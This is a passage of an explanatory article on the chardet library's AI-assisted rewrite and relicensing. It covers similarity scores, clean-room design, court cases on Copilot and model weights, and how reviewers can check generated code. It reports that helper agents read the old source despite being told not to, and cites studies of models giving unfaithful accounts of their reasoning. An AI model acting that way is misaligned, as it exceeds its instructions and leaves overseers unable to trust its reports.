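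Two days later, the agents read more than Blanchard had asked for. While adding support for old settings, they read two of version 6's files in full to check how it handled those settings. One file had 567 lines and included parts of Mozilla's design. Claude had already written the new detection engine, so the engine can't have come from that reading. The complete transcripts, which Blanchard has published, are unusually good evidence of what the agents saw during the project, but they can't show what Claude retained from training.

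### What low similarity can rule out

Blanchard compared the versions with JPlag, a tool that universities use to detect plagiarism. It ignores formatting and variable names and looks for matching sequences of tokens. Its average score accounts for the lengths of both programs, while its maximum score divides the matching tokens by the length of the shorter program.

| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
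|---|---|---|
| 5.1 and 5.2 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 2.3 and 3.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% |
| 5.2 and 6.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0 and 7.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |

The third row shows why the average is misleading. Version 6 kept the old detection code but added a huge amount of generated data, which lowered the average to 3.30 percent even though nobody doubts that version 6 derives from version 5.2. The maximum of 1.30 percent for version 7 is much better evidence. It comes from three matches totaling 47 tokens: import statements, the set-up of a command-line tool, and a list of language codes that happened to resemble a list of settings.

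The score makes it very unlikely that Claude copied long passages of the old Python code and renamed the variables. It is much weaker evidence against looser forms of copying. Even the ordinary revision from 2.3 to 3.0 lowered the maximum to 44 percent, and a deliberate rewrite could lower it further. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, points out that a translation into Lisp would also score very low, though most people would agree that it derived from the original. Functional memorisation can also leave almost no matching text.

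A second tool, Copydetect, found two more substantial overlaps. Both versions count zero bytes to recognise UTF-16, and both contain a table that pairs encodings, such as EUC-KR with CP949. Counting zero bytes is an obvious method, because UTF-16 stores every ordinary English letter with a zero byte. Blanchard argues that anyone could also arrive at the table independently. He may be right, but the agents had extracted a table of encoding names from the old file, so it is doubtful that they arrived at this one independently.

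He also ran `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line. It attributed all 3,931 new lines to Blanchard and none to Pilgrim, although Claude had written them. The command can detect some lines moved or copied from another file, but otherwise it shows who committed the code, so it is poor evidence of where the code came from.

The difference between the two programs is clearer from their designs than from any score. The old program ran dozens of probers side by side, each updating its own confidence level. The new one passes the text through 12 stages in a fixed order, and each stage either gives an answer or shortens the list of candidates. This is good evidence that Claude did not translate the old program piece by piece. Both programs use the same general techniques, but so do detectors from Google and Mozilla that share no code with chardet.

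### Why training complicates a clean room

Programmers have an established way to avoid such disputes. When Compaq cloned the basic software of the IBM PC in 1982, one team studied IBM's program and wrote a specification, and a second team wrote new code from it without seeing IBM's. Copyright forbids copying but allows independent creation. If the second team has never seen the original, any similarity must come from the specification, the nature of the task or chance.

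A clean room is therefore a way to prove that nobody copied, but the law doesn't require one. Blanchard cites a case in which Connectix copied Sony's software during development and an American appeals court still found fair use, partly because the finished product contained none of Sony's code.

Neither side of the chardet rewrite was independent of the old code. Blanchard wrote the specification after working on that code for more than a decade, and Claude had trained on it. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, suggests that AI can help by acting as a neutral party between those who write a specification and those who reimplement it. This works only if the model wasn't trained on the original, and for a popular open-source project it nearly always was. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, adds that outsiders can't confirm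 what Claude trained on.

A model trained only on permissively licensed code would come closer to a real clean room. Hanmongkolchai tried to produce the Quake function with one such model, Comma, but it was too weak. A stronger model might succeed, but someone would have to train it without the code that makes other models good at programming.

### Pilgrim's objection and the present position

Pilgrim, who had left public life online in 2011, opened an issue on the project's GitHub page within days of the release. He wrote that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. He argued that calling the program a complete rewrite made no difference because they had "ample exposure" to the original, and that using "a fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

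Pilgrim is right that this was not a clean room, and Blanchard agrees. But exposure to the older code doesn't by itself make a new program a derivative work. American courts also look for substantial similarity, and for software they often use a test from the 1992 case *Computer Associates v. Altai*. The court first describes the older program at several levels, from its overall purpose down to individual lines. It then sets aside ideas, standard programming practice and anything the task dictates. Finally, it compares what is left with the new program. A court would probably set aside the counting of zero bytes at the second step. It might keep a distinctive arrangement of modules, so a copied structure can infringe even if every line is different. The German lawyer Chan-jo Jun similarly argued that the comparison for chardet should cover architecture as well as text.

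Richard Fontana, who helped write the current version of the LGPL, sided with Blanchard on the legal question. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, he said he didn't "currently see any basis for concluding" that version 7 had to use the LGPL. As far as he knew, neither Pilgrim nor anyone else had identified protected material that survived from earlier versions. Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open source, thinks this is probably correct. Fontana's conclusion depends on what people had found so far, so a closer comparison of the two programs could change it.

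Blanchard has since replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which has no conditions. This avoids the separate question of whether anyone owns the copyright in code that a model wrote, because an owner would have no conditions to enforce. It doesn't answer Pilgrim's objection, because Blanchard can't give away rights that belong to someone else. Corbet expected the change to stand unless Pilgrim brought in lawyers, and no court appears to have considered the dispute.

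Much of the anger was about the name. Few people would have objected if Blanchard had published the code as a new library. He kept the name so that existing users would get the faster version automatically, but this meant releasing the program as the next version of chardet while also calling it independent of chardet.

Other projects worry about the same technique. According to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), Asahi Linux, which brought Linux to Apple's own processors, moved its code to the GPL in November after noticing people using language models to rewrite code and escape its licence. A stricter licence will help only if courts treat the rewritten code as a derivative work.

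### What courts have decided about reproduced code

The main American case on coding assistants began in 2022, when programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot. They relied on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing "copyright management information", which includes an author's name, a copyright notice and licence terms. Their complaint gave examples of Copilot reproducing their code almost word for word without this information.

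In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the programmers on this claim. Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, wrote for the court that Copilot does not remove the information from a copy of an existing work. By the programmers' own account, it creates a new work that never contained the information. The programmers had also argued that the companies removed the information when preparing the training data, but they had forfeited that argument, so the court declined to consider it.

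The lower court had also asked for guidance on whether the law has an "identicality" requirement, meaning that it applies only to identical copies, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github* records. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) quotes the higher court as answering that a similar work without the notice is not enough "without facts showing its removal or alteration". CCIA, a trade association that filed a brief for the defendants, acknowledges that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal.

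The ruling therefore doesn't make reproduced code safe to use. The programmers had not sued for ordinary copyright infringement, which doesn't require proof that anyone removed a notice. The case also includes two claims for breach of contract. Most open-source licences allow copying on conditions, most commonly that the copy include the author's name and notice. A company that distributes a long reproduced passage without them may still infringe the author's copyright, even if the programmer who accepted the suggestion didn't know where it came from.

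Courts have disagreed about whether training on copyrighted works is fair use. Lemley and Cooper count more than 100 pending lawsuits over generative AI. Two California courts held in 2025 that training language models on copyrighted works was fair use, although one stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. The Third Circuit held that it was not fair use for Ross Intelligence, a legal research company, to train its system on the summaries that the legal database Westlaw adds to court decisions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court explicitly said the case did not concern generative AI, and Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross has asked for a rehearing by the full court. Even if training is lawful, a particular output may infringe.

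### When a model contains a copy

Apart from whether training or output infringes copyright, courts must decide whether a model's weights are themselves a copy of material in the training data. If they are, a company could infringe by making the model, and so could anyone who downloads the weights, even if the model never outputs that material. Courts in Germany and England disagree, and no American court has decided the question.

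Lemley and Cooper explain that copyright law has trouble with this because a model assigns probabilities to tokens, whereas a file either contains a passage or doesn't. Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 100-token passage a probability of 99 percent. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it will reproduce the whole passage in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of attempts. At 95 percent per token, it will do so in about 0.6 percent of attempts. If it always picks the most likely token, it will reproduce the passage every time in both cases.

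They don't consider ease of extraction a satisfying test for a copy, but they think courts are most likely to adopt it under current law. The answer could then differ for each file a model trained on. Copilot's early model would probably have met the test for the Quake function, since the function's famous name was nearly enough to produce it. The evidence on chardet is inconclusive. Claude's flawed description suggests that the code is not easy to extract, but nobody has reported giving Claude the opening lines of an old prober and checking what it writes next.

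### One function, two possible histories

Most reviewers will never face a relicensed library. They will get a short function from an assistant and have to decide whether to accept it. Suppose a customer's name has to fit a database field that holds a limited number of bytes, and should end in "…" if it is too long. The assistant writes this:

```
def shorten(data, limit):
    if len(data) <= limit:
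        return data
    while limit > 0 and (data[limit] & 0xC0) == 0x80:
        limit -= 1
    return data[:limit]

def label(data, limit):
    if len(data) <= limit:
        return data
    return shorten(data, limit - 3) + ELLIPSIS
```

In UTF-8 a character takes one to four bytes, and every byte after the first begins with the bits 10. The loop checks the first byte that would be cut off. If that byte begins with 10, the cut would split a character, so the loop moves the cut back. The word "naïve" has six bytes because ï takes two. With a limit of 3, the cut would fall inside the ï, so `shorten` moves it to 2 and returns "na". The ellipsis takes three bytes, so `label` subtracts 3 before it calls `shorten`.

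The model very likely recalled the first function, at least as a technique, because programmers have written this loop many times. If the loop split characters in ordinary text, somebody would have noticed years ago. But that history is evidence only for the conditions in which people used the code. C programmers would usually give the limit an unsigned type, so it could never be negative, but in Python the limit can be −1, and a slice that ends at −1 keeps everything except the last byte.

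The second function, `label`, seems to be derived from the request, and it creates that condition. If the field holds two bytes, `label` passes −1 to `shorten`, which returns "naïv". With the ellipsis, the result is eight bytes long, two more than the original word and six more than the field can hold. A reviewer would miss this if they trusted the loop because it had long been in use, or if they checked only that `label` did what the request described for a typical name.

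Recalled code can also be out of date. UTF-8 allowed characters of five or six bytes until a 2003 revision of the standard, and a decoder recalled from an older program may still accept them. The loop in `shorten` is unaffected because it doesn't calculate how long a character should be.

A reviewer who suspects that the model recalled the code should therefore check what conditions the original relied on and what has changed since. If the model seems to have derived the code, the reviewer should pay more attention to the requirements, especially unusual inputs that no earlier user has tried. Most functions, including this one, contain both recalled and derived code, and the reviewer seldom knows which lines are which.

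### Checks that work without knowing the origin

Tests of behaviour apply equally to recalled and derived code. A property-based test is particularly useful for code without a record. The reviewer states what must be true of every result, and a tool generates inputs and looks for a counterexample. For `label`, the properties might be:

- The result never has more bytes than the limit.
- The result is valid UTF-8.
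- A name that fits comes back unchanged.
- A shortened name is the beginning of the original, followed by "…".
- One more character from the original would not have fitted.

Without the last property, a function that replaced every long name with a lone "…" would pass whenever the ellipsis fit in the field. Writing down the properties also exposes a gap in the request, because a two-byte field has no room for an ellipsis. The reviewer has to decide whether the function should then return an empty name, leave out the ellipsis or report an error, and knowing the code's source would not settle that.

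The result depends on which inputs the tool tries. If it uses only English text, its tests will never split a character. If it picks limits evenly from 0 to 999, only three of them (0, 1 and 2) trigger the fault. With long enough names, 100 tests then have about a 26 percent chance of finding it (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰), and 1,000 tests have about a 95 percent chance. For this reason, good tools try small and extreme values more often.

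Benchmarks check speed in the same way, and they also need awkward inputs. On valid text, the loop in `shorten` goes back at most three bytes. If an attacker sends a million bytes that all begin with the bits 10, and the limit is just under a million, the loop goes back nearly a million bytes. A benchmark that uses only customers' real names would not reveal this.

A formal proof covers every input. The reviewer, or another model, states the properties in a language such as Lean, and the proof checker confirms that the code satisfies them. A proof that `shorten` never splits a character would need to assume that the text is valid UTF-8 and that the limit is not negative. Having to state the second assumption would have revealed the fault in `label`.

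A proof can't show that the properties are the right ones. Some systems store the name "José" with a plain e followed by a separate two-byte accent. When `shorten` cuts this name to five bytes, it returns "Jose", which is valid and short enough but misspelt. Properties of the kind listed above still hold, because the accent counts as a separate character. Someone who knows how names work has to notice the mistake.

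### Searching for the source

A reviewer can't judge licensing from how code behaves, because correct code may still belong to someone else. The easiest check is to search for distinctive constants, names or comments, but `shorten` has few. Its constants, 0xC0 and 0x80, appear wherever programs handle UTF-8. An odd helper name or a comment with another project's bug number would be far more useful.

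A match can reveal known flaws as well as the licence. A programmer who traced the faulty JavaScript file server to its origin would have found comments from 2012 explaining how to attack it. Failing to find a match proves little, because the source may be private, the search index may be out of date, or the model may have changed the names. For example, searching chardet's old source for ME_TWO would find nothing, even though the state Claude was describing is there under another name.

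Automatic tools have similar limits. Copilot's code referencing compares about 150 characters with public repositories on GitHub. The loop in `shorten` has only about 70, so the comparison would include surrounding code, and even an exact copy of the loop might not match. OLMoTrace searches a model's training data, so a match is more informative, but it can do this only because OLMo's developers published that data. It also finds only exact wording.

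Licence scanners mostly read licence files, notices at the top of source files and lists of the packages a program uses. They work well for a library installed in the normal way. Generated code usually comes without a notice, so the scanners have nothing to read. If the model does supply a notice, it may be wrong, as it was for the Quake function. Some scanners also compare passages with a database of open-source code, but this method has the same weaknesses as any other text search.

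Blanchard could make a much more thorough comparison because everyone knew which program his might have copied. A reviewer of an ordinary pull request doesn't know which program to compare it with. The legal risk is small for a short, common loop, since there are few ways to write it. If a module is long and has an unusual structure, it may be worth comparing it directly with the two or three best-known open-source programs that do the same job.

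### Asking the model where its code came from

A reviewer can also ask the model, but its answer is generated text too, and the model has no record linking its weights to particular files. Claude's account of chardet mixed correct details with errors and invented names, all in the same confident style, and Blanchard could tell them apart only because he had the source. Models are sometimes right about such things. GPT-5.2, for example, was roughly right about when Django added `edit_only`.

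Experiments at Anthropic in 2025 give further reason for caution. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in schools.

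These models are old, and neither experiment asked where a piece of code came from. But a model can reread hints in its prompt and can't reread a file from training, so there is little reason to expect a more reliable account of the file. A model's claim that it wrote code independently is almost no evidence that it did. If it names a repository, the answer may be a useful lead, because a reviewer can look there.

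The log of an agent's actions is much better evidence, because the software around the model records each file and web page as the agent opens it. Blanchard told Claude not to read the old code, and only the log showed that its helpers had read it. A team that keeps these logs can at least find out what an agent read while working.
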